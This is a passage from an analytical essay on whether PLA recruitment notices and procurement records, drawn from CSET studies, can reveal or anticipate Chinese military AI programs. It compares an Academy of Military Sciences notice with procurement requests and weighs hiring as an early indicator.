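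The AMS team's notice is a good candidate for matching because it is unusually specific and dates from September 2024, within the period of both studies. A convincing match would be a request from AMS, or from a unit known to belong to it, for the same kind of work at about the same time. Some of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe are on related subjects:

| Work described by the AMS team | Nearest request in the 2026 study | What is missing |
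|---|---|---|
| Systems for testing AI | Deepfake detection models and three benchmark datasets | Buyer and exact date; it covers only one kind of AI |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | AI tools to detect backdoors, or hidden ways into a system | Buyer and exact date |
| Benchmarks for information technology | A measurement system for quantum computer software | Buyer and exact date; it covers a different technology |

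None of these is a match. The subjects are similar, but many PLA organizations need secure software. Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual requests because of their sensitivity, and the originals are no longer online, so readers cannot find out who issued them. The 2025 study is little help because McFaul and colleagues analyzed the companies and institutes that won contracts and did not trace the projects behind them.

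Starting from a known buyer doesn't solve the problem either. Two requests from July 2025 clearly come from NUDT, a university that recruits computer scientists, but they are for teaching and administrative software, so they don't confirm an AI program.

The lack of a matching procurement record is only slight evidence against an AMS program. The team was hiring its own developers, so it may not have needed a contractor. It may also have bought equipment through classified channels, or after December 2024, when the period covered by the studies ended. A dedicated search of tender archives under AMS's name could still find a match.

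Failing to find a match should count only slightly against a program's existence. Suppose, for illustration, that these studies had a 10% chance of finding a match if the program existed and a 2% chance if it didn't. Finding none would lower the probability that the program exists from 33% to about 31%. The lack of a match would be stronger evidence if researchers had a searchable archive of every public request, with each buyer named.

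A match could show that a unit was spending money on a task, which is better evidence of a program than a vacancy, but it would not show that the PLA had fielded anything. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests were for trials or prototypes, and they could not tell which ones led to working systems. CSET's definition of "AI-related" also includes data collection and processing, so it could cover something like NUDT's "intelligent" data system.

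Recruitment notices and award records may be more useful for comparing trends. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%, although they report it as 16%. If the number of PLA posts with AI duties also rose over that period, both series would suggest growing activity across the force, but neither would show which units were responsible.

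### Can hiring serve as an early indicator?

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judges that outsiders cannot accurately measure or describe how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces, because they lack systematic and reliable access to information. Recruitment notices don't overcome this problem because they have gaps and describe jobs vaguely.

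The best argument for using notices is that they can appear early. The Zhejiang notice came about two years before the alleged hacking began and almost nine years before Mandiant's report.

This argument is compatible with Nouwens's judgment, which is about AI that is already part of the force. Hiring is evidence of what a unit wants to be able to do later, and it can help an analyst decide which units to watch.

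Nouwens also suggests that if Chinese civilian organizations successfully adopt AI for making decisions, researchers could use their progress as a proxy for the PLA's likely progress toward AI-assisted command. This proxy is imperfect too, since a system that works for a delivery company may fail when an enemy is jamming its data.

However, a contract may sometimes be an earlier sign of a program than hiring. Many of the requests in the 2026 CSET study gave contractors only three to six months to deliver, while civilian applicants for the 2027 intake will wait about six months just for the first approvals. A unit could therefore buy and test a prototype before a recruit arrives to work on it.

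A notice is most useful when it leads to a prediction analysts can check. The AMS team wanted someone to organize work on national standards, and published Chinese standards normally name the organizations that drafted them. If AMS or its innovation institute is listed as a drafter of an AI-testing standard in the next few years, that would be good evidence that the team's work went beyond recruitment. If neither is listed, the team may have worked only on military standards, which the PLA can keep out of public view.
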